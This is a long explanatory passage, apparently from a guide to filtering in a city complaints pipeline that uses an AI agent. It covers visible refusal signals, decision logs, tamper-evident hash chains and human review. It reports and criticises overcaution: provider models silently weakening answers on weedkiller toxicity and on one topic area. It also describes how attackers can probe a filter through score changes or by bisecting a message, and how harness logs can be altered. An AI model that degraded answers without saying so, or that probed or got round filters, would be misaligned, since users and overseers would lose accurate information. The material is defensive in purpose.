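The city receives thousands of copies of an advert for cheap medicines, sent from forged addresses. The sender is clearly an adversary, but not a very dangerous one, since the worst result is that an officer deletes the advert. Preventing such a modest harm would not justify letting an ordinary spam filter act silently. But the loss from mistakes is also small if the filter removes only word-for-word copies of a known bulk mailing, because residents almost never write complaints that match one.

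The city could therefore drop exact matches silently and treat everything else more cautiously. A message that only resembles spam could go to a folder that somebody checks, or the server could refuse it while the sender's server is still connected. To support a claim that silent dropping is 99.9% precise, labellers would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen dropped messages and find no harmless ones. That would take 50 hours at a minute each, but the work should go much faster because the matches are nearly identical.

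### A complaint that quotes a threat

A resident writes that her neighbour has threatened to set fire to her car, and she quotes his exact words. The filter, which exists to stop people who threaten city staff, classes her message as a threat even though she is not an adversary. People who do threaten staff rarely send hundreds of variations to find one that gets through, and most of them want the staff to know what they think.

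The filter shouldn't hide even a genuine threat from staff, who may need to warn a colleague or call the police. It is also likely to be imprecise here, because filters easily mistake quoted abuse for actual abuse. Such a mistake could leave someone in danger while she waits for a reply.

Dropping the message fails on almost every question, and so does doing it silently. The city should hold the message for a trained staff member and tell the sender at once that someone will read it. If staff need protection from the language, the city can put a warning before the text, because the complaint itself has to reach them.

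### A weakened answer

The agent asks a provider's model how dangerous the neighbour's weedkiller is to children. The provider's classifier mistakes the question for research into poisons, and the model leaves out the most important part of the answer without flagging the omission. The agent then tells the parks department that the risk is low.

Someone may well try to use detailed toxicology to hurt people, and the provider has good reason not to help them. Silent filtering might be acceptable if the decision depended only on how much harm the filter prevents. But the city has no figure for the provider's precision, and a wrongly filtered user can't discover the mistake from the answer. Any error also spreads to every later step that relies on the answer, including decisions about which playground to inspect.

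A visible fallback or refusal withholds dangerous details just as well as silently weakening the answer, and it lets the agent look elsewhere or pass the case to a person. Anthropic chose visible fallbacks for biology and chemistry, where it thought the possible harm was greatest. A provider that wanted to weaken answers silently would have to show that visible refusals had failed to keep attackers out and that silent weakening did better. No published test has shown that.

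The city can't apply any of these questions to weakening it doesn't know about. Before building on a provider's model, it should therefore ask whether the provider ever reduces the quality of an answer without sending a signal. If the provider won't rule this out, the city should choose another model for safety-related questions.

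## Telling people and programs that something was filtered

Once the city has decided that a filter shouldn't remove messages without telling anyone, it has to decide whom to tell. A filtered message can require up to four notices, each with different information, because each recipient can do something different about the loss.

| Recipient | What it needs to know | What it can then do |
|---|---|---|
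| Next program | How many items are missing, and whether another attempt could succeed | Report a gap instead of an absence, retry, or pass the case to a person |
| Operator | Which filter acted, on which message, under which rule and with what score | Release the message, correct the filter, or notice a sudden rise |
| Sender | What the filter stopped, what won't happen as a result, and how to reach a person | Send it again, ring, or ask for a review |
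| Reader of the result | What the answer leaves out, and which model wrote it | Look further before acting |

Some cases need fewer messages. If a filter removes a web page from the agent's search results, the city doesn't have to write to the page's author. If a resident asks a question and also reads the answer, one message can serve both purposes.

The notice to the reader is the easiest to forget because the filter may have run several steps earlier. In the playground case, every step from the archive search to the monthly report would have to pass on the number of withheld complaints, preferably through ordinary code rather than the agent's own wording. The report could then include a note that the ranking omits one complaint.

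### What Anthropic's refusal message contains

A notice to a program is a set of fields with fixed names. When a safety classifier on one of its current models declines a request, Anthropic sends back these:

| Field | Content in a refusal | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP status | 200, the code for success | Not rely on it |
| `stop_reason` | "refusal" | Check this first |
| `content` | Nothing, or the start of an answer | Discard any partial answer |
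| `category` | One of five policy areas, or nothing | Log it, but work without it |
| `explanation` | A sentence for people to read, or nothing | Display it, but not search it for keywords, since the wording changes |
| `recommended_model` | Sometimes the name of another model to try, if the operator has set up a fallback | Treat it as a hint |
| `model` | The model that produced the message | Log it |

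The categories are cyber harm, biological harm, work on competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and a general one for the rest of the usage policy. Claude Fable 5 at first silently weakened its answers on a subject close to work on competing models. Users' complaints led Anthropic to make that safeguard visible. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger any category except the one for private reasoning.

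If the operator has set up a fallback, another model can answer within the same call. The response looks like any other, except that the `model` field shows which model answered and a `fallback` block marks where the output switches from one model to the other. The block lists both models and the category that caused the switch, if there is one. The `usage.iterations` list records every attempt, including the declined one.

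Code can misread these messages in several ways. Suppose the agent asks how dangerous the neighbour's weedkiller is, and the classifier declines. A program that checks only for errors treats the response as a success and passes the empty `content` field to the ranking step, which might treat it as "no hazard". Model testers have the same problem. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a guide to the institute's testing software, explains that a refused task typically scores zero, just like a task the model tried and failed. The software can be set to raise an error on a refusal instead, and the city would want the same behaviour wherever a missing answer could look reassuring. The software also renames Anthropic's stop reason from "refusal" to "content_filter", so searching its logs for "refusal" could miss every case.

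A program that recognises refusals by their category will also miss some, because Anthropic leaves the category empty when a refusal doesn't fit a named area. Anthropic describes this as normal and permanent.

After a fallback, Anthropic keeps a record for about an hour of which model answered, and normally sends later turns in the conversation straight to it. No model declined those turns, so they have no `fallback` block. If the older model answers ten more turns and the city's program looks only for the block, the program will credit the first answer to the older model but wrongly credit the next ten to the newer one. The `model` field and the list of attempts still identify the model that answered. However, when an answer arrives piece by piece, the `model` field in the opening piece can be wrong, because it names the model that the city requested and the switch can happen partway through.

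Fallback settings don't carry over to model calls that a tool makes while it runs, and they don't work for batches, in which an operator submits many requests together. A refused item in a batch comes back marked "succeeded", so a city that processed each night's mail as a batch could see a perfect success rate every morning, however many items the classifier had declined.

To catch lost requests, Anthropic suggests counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alert about the gap between them. If the city records 40 refusals and 37 fallback answers, three requests went unanswered. Turns that go straight to the fallback model add fallback answers without adding refusals, so the city should count them separately. Otherwise, twelve such turns would raise the fallback answers to 49 and hide the three lost requests.

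### OpenAI's error code

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, when OpenAI flags a cybersecurity request, the program that sent it receives an error with the code `cyber_policy`, which ordinary monitoring would pick up. In a streamed answer, the error can arrive partway through, so the program has to throw away the part it has already received.

The code is easy to notice but ambiguous. For customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, it may mean that a classifier flagged a single request as suspicious. For any customer, it may mean that suspicious activity has passed a threshold and OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn access to the model. Rewording the request might help in the first case but not in the second. Customers who think OpenAI has limited them by mistake and can't wait out the seven-day period have to contact support.

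The second meaning matters a great deal to an operator with many users. OpenAI lets operators attach a separate identifier to each user's requests. If they do, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. If they don't, it may cut off the whole organisation. One resident who kept sending the city questions about breaking into networks could then stop the handling of everybody's complaints for days, and the city would owe a notice to thousands of people who had never triggered a filter.

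### Feedback that an agent can use

Both companies' messages tell a program that a filter stopped something. A guard can go further and tell the agent what to correct. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, tested agents on 580 tasks such as managing calendars and answering customers, and built a guard that inspects every tool call before it runs. It gives one of three verdicts:

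1. **Pass.** The call runs.
2. **Corrective feedback.** The guard returns a specific fault, such as a missing user ID, and the agent revises its plan and tries again, up to twice.
3. **Block.** If the fault remains after both retries, the guard stops the call for good and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback so far.

Without the guard, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 tasks. With it, the agent completed 30 of those and failed only two of the 429 it had previously completed. Adding safety instructions to the prompt instead of using the guard raised the model's overall score by only 0.4 points. The guard mostly looked for mistakes an agent can correct, such as skipped steps and needless calls. These figures therefore don't show how well feedback works when a filter flags content the agent can't change, such as a toxic safety sheet.

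One of the benchmark's test cases is a good model for a notice about missing documents. A customer asks for all recent orders, and the tool returns three orders, a total of five and a note that the results are partial. The agent is supposed to report the three orders, point out that two are missing and invent nothing. The city's archive search could return a total and a note too.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) compared a bare denial with one that explained which requirement the agent had not met. Explanations reduced blocked calls across five models from 983 to 719, largely because agents stopped repeating the same forbidden call. The share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, though that increase could be due to chance.

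The wording of a notice doesn't help every model. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compared interventions in agents' work that included a visible warning with the same interventions without any text. GLM-4.7 did better with the warning, but Qwen-3-8B did better without it in one version of the test, apparently because the text distracted it. MiniMax-M2.1 did substantially worse when its own short explanation of the flagged action replaced the standard warning. An operator should therefore test a notice on the model that will read it, and test it again after changing models.

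### Do explanations change what people do?

Most of the evidence on people comes from Reddit. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of further removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. A newer study by Shan and Qiu, reported in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026), covers about 10,000 users and 99,000 posts. It linked removals to fewer later violations and more upvotes, and the links were stronger when moderators gave reasons.

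Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger set of 11.8 million removal messages, sent between 2021 and 2025, in *Who, Why, and How*. They compared messages from bots, individual moderators and shared accounts that represent a whole team. For each user, they estimated the probability of withdrawal (an unusually steep drop in posting), resistance (an unusually high rate of further removals) and compliance (neither).

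Messages from bots worked best. On average, people were 8.5 percentage points more likely to withdraw after a message from a team than after one from a bot, and 7.2 points more likely after one from an individual moderator. Compliance was 7.8 points higher after a bot's message than after a team's, and 4.5 points higher than after an individual's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take an automatic message less personally, and that a faceless team makes an appeal seem hopeless.

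Differences in the problems that bots and teams wrote about could explain at least part of the gap. About 55% of the bots' messages concerned problems with the account, such as being too new to post, compared with 18% of the teams' messages. Someone who only has to wait a few days has little reason to give up. The bots' advantage persisted within each type of violation, but bots probably also get the clearest cases of each type.

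Longer messages were associated with more resistance, especially after serious violations. The association was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems. Reasoned explanations were associated with less resistance when the rule concerned formatting, which people can easily fix once they know the rule. For a city, these findings favour a short notice that gives a reason the sender can act on.

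These studies are large, but their main weakness is that nobody assigned the explanations at random. Moderators may write explanations mostly for people who seem willing to listen. Simply comparing behaviour before and after a removal can also mislead. Suppose 1,000 people each break a rule in one post out of ten, purely by chance, and moderators remove one offending post from each. About 900 of them will follow the rules in their next post even if the removal has no effect. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) tried to isolate the effect of removal in one Reddit debating community. They found that removal reduced rule-breaking immediately afterwards, but found no evidence that it caused any other improvement.

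Zhou's data also can't show whether a notice is better than no notice, because every removal in the dataset came with one. And a user who learned to evade the filter would count as compliant.

More importantly for the city, these studies measure whether rule-breakers behave better, but about half the people its filter stops have broken no rule. For them, a notice succeeds if their message reaches a person in time. The city could run its own trial by sending one wording to a random half of the senders each month and another to the rest, then comparing how many of the roughly 990 harmless messages reached staff. One month would be enough to detect a difference of about nine percentage points, though someone would have to label all 1,890 dropped messages, which would take about 32 hours at a minute each.

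### Do explanations make a removal seem fair?

*Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021) randomised the explanation given for removing a post. The researchers showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal an offensive post, then a notice that a moderator had removed it. The notice either stated only that the post broke the rules, added a link to the rules, or named the specific violation (profanity or hate speech).

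Naming the fault made the decision seem more transparent, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, but no fairer. Compared with no explanation, the link to the rules lowered ratings of the outcome's fairness by 0.28 points and trust by 0.26. The drop in fairness ratings occurred mainly when participants believed that an algorithm had made the decision. Busy organisations are likely to send this kind of automatic notice with a link to the guidelines.

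The participants were bystanders, and the posts really were offensive. Someone whose legitimate complaint was filtered out may care much more about the reason. In the Reddit survey of people whose own posts had been removed, those who received an explanation did rate the removal as fairer, though this was only a correlation.

The penalty also affects how fair a removal seems. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (Cai, Patel and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller experiment in which 200 Americans were told about removed posts and, in every case, which policy the post had broken. When the post was offensive but legal, participants rated removal with a warning about 4.2 out of 5 for fairness and removal with a permanent ban about 3.7. The explanation was equally specific in both cases, so better wording is unlikely to make up for a harsh penalty.

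### A useless notice and a useful one

Suppose the filter has stopped the weedkiller complaint because of the attached safety sheet. The city could send this:

> We could not process your submission because it violates our terms of use. Our guidelines have more information. We ask that you not reply to this message.

Or it could send this:

> Our staff have not received the report you sent on 3 June about weedkiller beside the Mill Lane playground. An automatic check stopped it because of the attached file, "safety-sheet.pdf". The check looks for dangerous instructions and sometimes makes mistakes. Nobody has read your report or inspected the playground. To have a person read it, reply to this message or ring 555-0142 by 3 July and quote case 48213. We will keep your report until then. You can also send it again without the attachment. If a child may be ill, ring the emergency services now.

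The first notice doesn't identify the message, so a resident who has sent one message about the playground and another about a broken streetlight can't tell which one failed. The second gives the date and subject. It leaves out the neighbour's name and the text of the complaint, because the notice could reach a stranger if the sender's address was forged or mistyped.

"Could not be processed" also leaves the consequences unclear, because a resident might assume that someone at the city has at least seen the report. The second notice says that nobody has, so the resident knows that the playground is still a problem and that waiting won't help.

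The first notice tells the resident that they broke the rules, although the filter is wrong about half the time. The second correctly attributes the decision to an automatic check and says that the check makes mistakes. Zhou's results give no reason to think that people would react better to a notice in the name of a "complaints team".

The reason in the first notice applies to every message the filter stops, so it helps nobody. Such reasons are common even where the law requires more. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that EU law obliges platforms to give users a specific statement of reasons, including the facts they relied on and the options for redress. But *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) reports that most of the statements platforms submit to the EU's public database cite only a breach of the platform's terms. Naming the attachment takes a few more words and lets the resident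 solve the problem in a minute. A notice to Ray Kennedy in Rochdale would have needed to name the word "erection", because he could not otherwise have guessed what was wrong with a planning objection.

The first notice doesn't allow replies, while the second gives ways to reach a person in writing and by phone, and a date by which to do so. If the complaint had concerned a planning application, that date would have to fall before the deadline for objections. The city should also send the notice in the language of the original message, since its filter may make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

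### How much to tell a likely abuser

A useful notice to the sender leaves out the score, the threshold and the rule's exact wording. The score would help an attacker most. If rewording a message lowers its score from 0.93 to 0.91, the attacker learns that the change helped, even though the filter still blocked the message. A notice saying only that the message was blocked would not reveal this. A resident gains nothing from knowing that a complaint scored 0.91, so the score belongs in the operator's notice.

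Withholding the words that triggered a filter protects the filter less than it seems to. Suppose one line in a 64-line message triggers it. An attacker who learns only whether each message got through can send half of the lines, work out which half contains the trigger, and repeat with that half. This finds the line in six messages, because 2⁶ = 64. Hiding the line therefore delays an attacker by only six messages, but it may stop a resident, who won't run this search, from ever getting a complaint through. The search works less well against a classifier that judges the text as a whole, but with such a classifier there is often no single line to name anyway.

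AI companies discourage probing rather than hide the block. Anthropic charges for some refusals, even when the model has produced no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards. It charges only for refusals involving biology, competing models and private reasoning, where it measures few false positives, so honest customers rarely pay for its mistakes. OpenAI withdraws access after repeated suspicious activity. A city can't charge residents for complaints, but it can limit how many versions of a blocked message it checks automatically each day and send the rest to staff.

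The city also needs a way to identify likely abusers. One blocked message isn't enough evidence, because the filter's precision is 48%. Better evidence is a dozen near-copies of a blocked message within an hour, or a threat that a staff member has read and confirmed. The city could send those senders a shorter notice that it is holding their message, with the phone number but no reason. If the city has misjudged one of them, a clerk can look up the full reason and explain it over the phone. The call takes a resident five minutes, which is far too slow for anyone who needs a thousand attempts.

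## Keeping a log that can answer for each decision

A city clerk who takes a call about a block can explain it only if the city recorded the reason at the time. Horowhenua District Council could not produce such a record for three of the people whose emails it diverted. To avoid this, an operator needs a decision log, a stored record of each decision the filter makes.

### Working out what to record

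*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) starts with a question that somebody will have to settle, identifies the fact the answer depends on, and adds a field to the log for that fact. For example, a record that an agent sent an email isn't enough to establish whether protected data left the organisation. The log also needs the type of data and the type of destination. It is easier to keep whatever the software already produces, but then people discover only later which questions they can't settle from the log.

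Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if compliance with a rule depends on a field that nobody recorded, the log can't show whether the system complied, however many events it contains. If the city logged a million scores without the thresholds, it couldn't show that the filter had applied its threshold correctly to any of them.

Here is a full record for the weedkiller complaint, with the question you can answer from each field. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different hash.

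| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Which decision is this? | Decision 0603-0417, case 48213 |
| What did the filter stop? | Email received 3 June 2026, 09:14:07; hashes of its text and of "safety-sheet.pdf"; full text in the restricted store until 3 July |
| Where did it act? | Incoming check, before the agent and the archive |
| Which filter and version? | Harm check 4.2, city settings 17 |
| Under which rule? | D3, dangerous instructions, triggered by the attachment |
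| With what score and threshold? | 0.91, threshold 0.80 |
| Who approved the threshold? | Head of resident services, 12 May 2026 |
| What did the filter do? | Dropped the message and left a placeholder in the archive |
| Who was told? | Sender, by email, 3 June, 09:14:31; case officers, in the daily summary, 4 June |
| Which later steps did it affect? | Archive search for the playground ranking, 24 June: two cases found, one withheld |
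| Did anyone review it? | Reviewer 17, 25 June: harmless |
| Did anyone reverse it? | Message released 25 June; ranking redone 26 June |

The city can't fill in the last four rows when the filter acts, so later events should go into the log as new entries with the same decision number. That way, nobody has to edit an old entry. The placeholder makes the link to the archive search possible. It contains the decision number and the playground's name but none of the complaint, so a search for the playground finds it and records that one item is missing.

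The approval row matters because a score of 0.91 means little if nobody knows who set the threshold or why. For this reason, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) defines an audit trail as a record that links technical events to approvals and waivers. The rule should have a fixed code, as *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) requires for every denial, because the wording of explanations changes, which would make it hard to count old and new decisions together.

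Commercial filters supply some of these fields. AWS's *BedrockGuardrailDetails* has fields for which guardrail acted, whether it checked the input or the output, and whether it intervened. The operator has to add the notice, the later steps and the review, because they happen outside the filter.

The filter should also write a short entry for every message it lets through. Otherwise, a day with no entries could mean either that nothing harmful arrived or that the filter had stopped running.

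### What the agent's own log misses

Agents run inside a harness, the software that passes messages to the model, calls tools for it and usually writes the log. For example, the testing tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) stores everything the harness gave the model before each call, so a researcher can read what the agent saw instead of guessing from its answer. In the playground case without the placeholder, such a log would contain the two cases the search returned but nothing about weedkiller.

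A log can also omit blocks that happen during the agent's own work. For example, a policy check might block an agent's email, and the agent might then rewrite it and send it with a person's approval. Nian and colleagues point out that if the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around them.

SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, leaves gaps in its log. It accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends more than one in a reply, the harness rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Hearsay* that calls were missing for this or one similar reason in 19 of 28 runs, and each of those logs looked complete. They noticed only because they had kept a separate record outside the harness. Such gaps were much rarer in the other four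 harnesses they tested.

A log should explicitly record missing information. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends distinguishing between evidence withheld under a policy and evidence the system never captured. For instance, if the city deletes the text of a complaint after 30 days, the log should record the deletion. Otherwise, an investigator might conclude that the city never had the text.

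### Who should write the record

The component that makes the decision should record it. NVIDIA's filter software marks its own trace when it blocks a request. A gateway, a program that all requests to a model pass through, can do the same. Kong's *Log blocked request and response content* describes a gateway option that saves the original text of anything the filter blocks.

The agent is a poor choice for keeping the log, because it never sees what the filter dropped and an attacker who took it over could erase the evidence. The US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026). Guidance from an international meeting of AI safety experts in Singapore in May 2026 divides the work. Developers build the logging and give users a way to inspect what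 an agent did for them. Deployers protect the logs against tampering and use them when something goes wrong. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software keeps the records consistent.

If a filter writes the only record of its own decisions, anyone relying on that record still has to trust the filter. Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the log. To test whether careful reading could make up for this, they changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people which logs had been altered. The model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. When three people judged each log by majority vote, they flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

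Comparing the log with an outside record worked far better. In the strictest test, with every rule fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and never falsely reported an alteration in 84 clean logs. All the tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes, so these rates may not hold for a pipeline that runs for months.

The city already has an outside record in its mail server, which sees each message before the filter does. If the server gives every message a number, the two logs should agree:

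received = passed + dropped, or 100,000 = 98,110 + 1,890.

If the filter's log lists only 1,887 dropped messages, three more have disappeared without a record. The city should compare the message numbers as well as the totals, since a duplicate entry could hide a missing one. The same check works for retrieved documents.

This comparison can't detect everything. When Dai and colleagues made a harness send the model and the log the same false report about a test that had failed, their record of messages to the model contained the false report too. A separate record of how each program had ended exposed it in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The city faces a similar problem if a provider silently weakens an answer, because the answer is already weak when it arrives and only the provider's own log could show what happened.

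### An unaltered log can still be incomplete

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the software wrote them. It is complete if every decision has an entry. Suppliers often advertise "tamper-proof" logs, but tamper-proofing at best protects a log's integrity and doesn't make it complete.

The usual method is a hash chain:

1. The software writes entry 1 and computes its hash, say 7c. (Real hashes are much longer.)
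2. It writes entry 2, which includes 7c, and computes the hash of the whole entry, say e1.
3. It writes entry 3, which includes e1, and continues in the same way.

Suppose entry 2 records that the filter dropped a message with a score of 0.71, although the threshold for dropping was 0.80. Somebody later changes the score to 0.91 to hide the fault. This changes the hash of entry 2, but entry 3 still contains the original hash, e1, so the mismatch reveals the change.

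The last entry has no such protection because, as *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out, no later entry contains its hash. Somebody with full access to the file could also change an old entry and recompute every hash after it. The city can address both problems by sending the latest hash to an outside auditor every night. If anyone later changed an entry already in the log, the recomputed hash would not match the auditor's copy.

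None of this helps if the filter drops a complaint and never writes an entry. The next decision becomes the next entry, and every hash matches. Dai and colleagues showed this by adding a hash chain to a coding tool's log. In 14 runs they made the tool leave out the model's reply, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

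Digital signatures have the same limit, because they cover only existing entries. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that a stored hash can prove a record existed and hasn't changed, but not that its contents are true.

### What the city can claim from its log

Suppose the city announces that it notifies everyone whose message it drops. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies four things. For the city they might be:

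- **The policy and its version.** Version 3 of the notice policy requires a notice within a day of every drop, except for exact copies of known bulk mailings.
- **The actions and period.** The claim covers everything the incoming filter dropped in June 2026.
- **The records and who writes them.** The mail server logs incoming messages, the filter logs its decisions, and a separate outgoing server logs the notices.
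- **The decision rule.** This sets out in advance which findings would support the claim and which would contradict it.

There are then three possible verdicts. The records contradict the claim if the filter dropped a message covered by the policy and a complete outgoing log contains no notice for it. They support the claim only if the city can account for every incoming message and match every drop to a notice. Otherwise the claim is undecidable. For example, if a disk failure destroyed an hour of the outgoing log, a missing notice might have gone out during that hour, so it would be wrong to report a violation.

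Zhao also proves that the filter's log can't support the claim alone. If the filter had dropped one more message in June without recording it, and nobody had notified the sender, the log would be identical. No method that reads only this log can distinguish the two cases, even if the log has signatures and a hash chain. In an invented example, a signed log lists three emails from an agent, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account.

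The log entry for an approval has to identify exactly what the reviewer approved. If reviewer 17 releases the weedkiller complaint, the entry should include the hash of the message the reviewer read, because "case 48213 approved" could also refer to a version with a different attachment. Even a complete entry can't show whether the reviewer understood the message.

The method is careful, but Zhao acknowledges that it is untested. Its most useful advice for a buyer is to ask any supplier who says its logs are complete which record the agent doesn't write. The EU AI Act requires some systems to keep logs automatically, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

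### Entries that never reach the disk

Records also disappear by accident. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a log to which several programs wrote at the same time:

| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The tests also left 12 torn lines, which contained only part of a record. The same system had recorded everything when only one program wrote at a time, so an ordinary test before launch would have missed the fault.

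At the eight-writer rate, about 590 of the city's 1,890 dropped messages would have no record. The city should lose far fewer records if the filter handles messages as they arrive, because it would rarely drop two at the same time. Losses could approach the test rates if the city processed each night's mail in one batch with eight copies of the filter running.

Jing fixed the fault by adding a lock that lets only one program write at a time, and by making each program write its record in one piece and wait until it was saved to disk. Losses fell to zero in every repetition with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without warning, so a separate check has to count them.

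A crash can also leave a decision in effect with no record of it, because many systems return the decision first and save the record a moment later. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) built a system that returns a signed receipt with each decision. The receipt shows whether the record was already safely on disk. If a write fails, the system stops rather than continue with a gap in the log.

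With four programs sending requests at once, waiting for the disk raised the typical time per decision from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut throughput from about 27,000 decisions a second to about 240. Beshane measured this on one computer with a very simple filter. The slowdown would hardly matter to the city, which could still record all 100,000 of the month's decisions in about seven minutes. The filter on retrieved documents would need about a fifth of a second to record 50 decisions, which is also tolerable.

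The city should therefore write the record before dropping the message, and hold the message if it can't write the record. It could also include the receipt in the notice, so that the resident would have proof of the decision if the log entry later disappeared. But this doesn't help if the system drops a message without issuing a receipt, and Beshane accepts that an operator who controls the signing key could leave out records before sealing a batch.

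### Keeping the dropped text

A reviewer can't judge the weedkiller complaint from its score, so somebody has to keep the text. But a store of everything the filter dropped would contain threats, medical details, accusations against neighbours and possibly material that is illegal to hold. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that keeping everything can expose private records to developers and auditors who don't need them. It recommends limits on what the records can be used for, who can see them and how long they are stored, and a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires.

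An operator may be keeping blocked or masked text without realising it. When Amazon's guardrails block a message or mask personal data, the original can remain readable in the logs, according to the security company Prowler. A resident's card number could then be hidden from the agent but visible to anyone with access to the log. For redactions, the city should record the type and position of what the filter removed, but not the text itself.

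Guidance differs on how much to store. The standard *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, from the software security group OWASP, requires operators to log the filter's decision, the model version and a hash of the input, but not the text by default. NVIDIA also makes *content capture* optional. The guidance from the Singapore meeting calls for developers to record inputs, outputs and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes a log format for agents, excludes reasoning because it differs between models, may be private, and may be covered by a provider contract that forbids customers to log it. A log of filtering decisions can omit the agent's reasoning with little loss, because the filter acted on a score and a rule.

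Leaving out the dropped text costs much more:

| What the city keeps | Can it release a harmless message? | Can it measure precision? | Can it settle a later dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text, indefinitely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All text for 30 days | Yes, if somebody asks in time | Yes, if labellers finish in time | After that, only with the sender's copy |
| Hashes and log fields | Only if the sender supplies it again | No | Only with an exact copy |
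| Text of a random 400 of the 1,890 | For about 21% of messages | Yes, within about five points | For the same 21% |

Full storage allows the most uses, but the possible damage from a leak grows every month. Sampled storage is enough to measure errors, but a reviewer would have nothing to read for four out of five residents.

Beshane notes that hashes don't conceal information that is easy to guess. There are only ten million seven-digit phone numbers, so an ordinary computer can hash them all in under a minute and find the match. Hashing with a secret key stored apart from the log would prevent this. Hashes also can't identify the near-copies that suggest an attacker is probing the filter, because changing one letter produces an unrelated hash. Anthropic gives a similar reason for temporarily keeping prompts and outputs for its most capable models. Some attacks consist of hundreds of slight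 variations that can be detected only when viewed together. By default, none of its staff can read the stored data, and human review requires a controlled procedure.

Different parts of a record can also be kept for different lengths of time. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer's chat as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Once the text is deleted, the scores can still show how strict a filter was in a given year, but nobody can work out how often it was wrong.

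A combination would work best for the city. It could keep all dropped text for 30 days, to match the deadline in its notices, and longer for any message under review. It could keep the random sample until the labellers have finished, and the log fields for two years. These periods are a judgement, and the law may require others. Material that is illegal to possess needs a separate procedure, which the city should agree on with its lawyers and the police before it turns the filter on.

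The city should keep the text of messages in a separate store and put only its hash in the log. If the chained log entries contained the text, deleting it after 30 days would break the chain and look like tampering. Few people should have access to the store, and the city should record each time somebody opens a message.

Residents should also be able to see the record of their own message. *When Agents Act Unwatched* found that several agent systems produced detailed logs for developers but none for the people whose work or accounts had changed. The resident who reported the weedkiller could receive the record above without the score, the threshold or the reviewer's name.

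## Human review and appeals

A reviewer read the weedkiller complaint on 25 June, 22 days after the filter dropped it and one day after the parks department's search missed it. If somebody had read it on 3 June, the city would have had nothing to redo. A person can check a filter's decision before it takes effect, in a random sample afterwards, or when the sender appeals. For the city's 1,890 dropped messages a month, the load would be roughly this:

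| When a person reads the message | Messages read | Staff time | Harmless messages recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drop takes effect | 1,890 | 95 hours | 990 |
| In a sample afterwards | 400 | 7 hours | 210 |
| On appeal | 117 | 20 hours | 99 |

A full review takes about three minutes, compared with one minute for a labeller, because the reviewer also opens attachments, decides where the message should go and records why. An appeal takes perhaps ten minutes, since somebody has to consider and answer the sender's argument. The last row is based on the assumption that one in ten senders of harmless messages appeals (99 of 990), as does one in 50 of the other senders (18 of 900). All three rows depend on the assumption that reviewers are always right.

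Reading every flagged message first takes about 60% of one full-time job. Appeals take less staff time overall, but they recover only a tenth of the harmless messages and take about 12 minutes for each one recovered, compared with just under six when staff read everything. The city should therefore hold flagged messages instead of dropping them, and have staff read them all except exact copies of known adverts. The filter still saves a great deal of work, because nobody has to check the other 98,110 messages for threats.

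This doesn't work everywhere in the pipeline. If the agent reads ten documents for each message that gets through and the filter removes 1% of them, reviewers would have to check nearly 10,000 documents a month, which would take about 490 hours. At that stage the city has to rely on checking samples, and on having a person look at a withheld document when an answer depends on it. OpenAI recommends a similar division for agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, in which software denies unauthorised tool calls, a person approves ambiguous or high-risk changes, and nothing runs if the review is unavailable.

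Better software can also send the right cases to human reviewers. Instagram's nudity classifier once removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms, even though the image was headed "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. The case went to the Oversight Board, a body of 21 human rights experts that reviews decisions by Meta, Instagram's owner. Meta then improved how its software reads text in images. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed automatically, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*.

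### Which messages to read first

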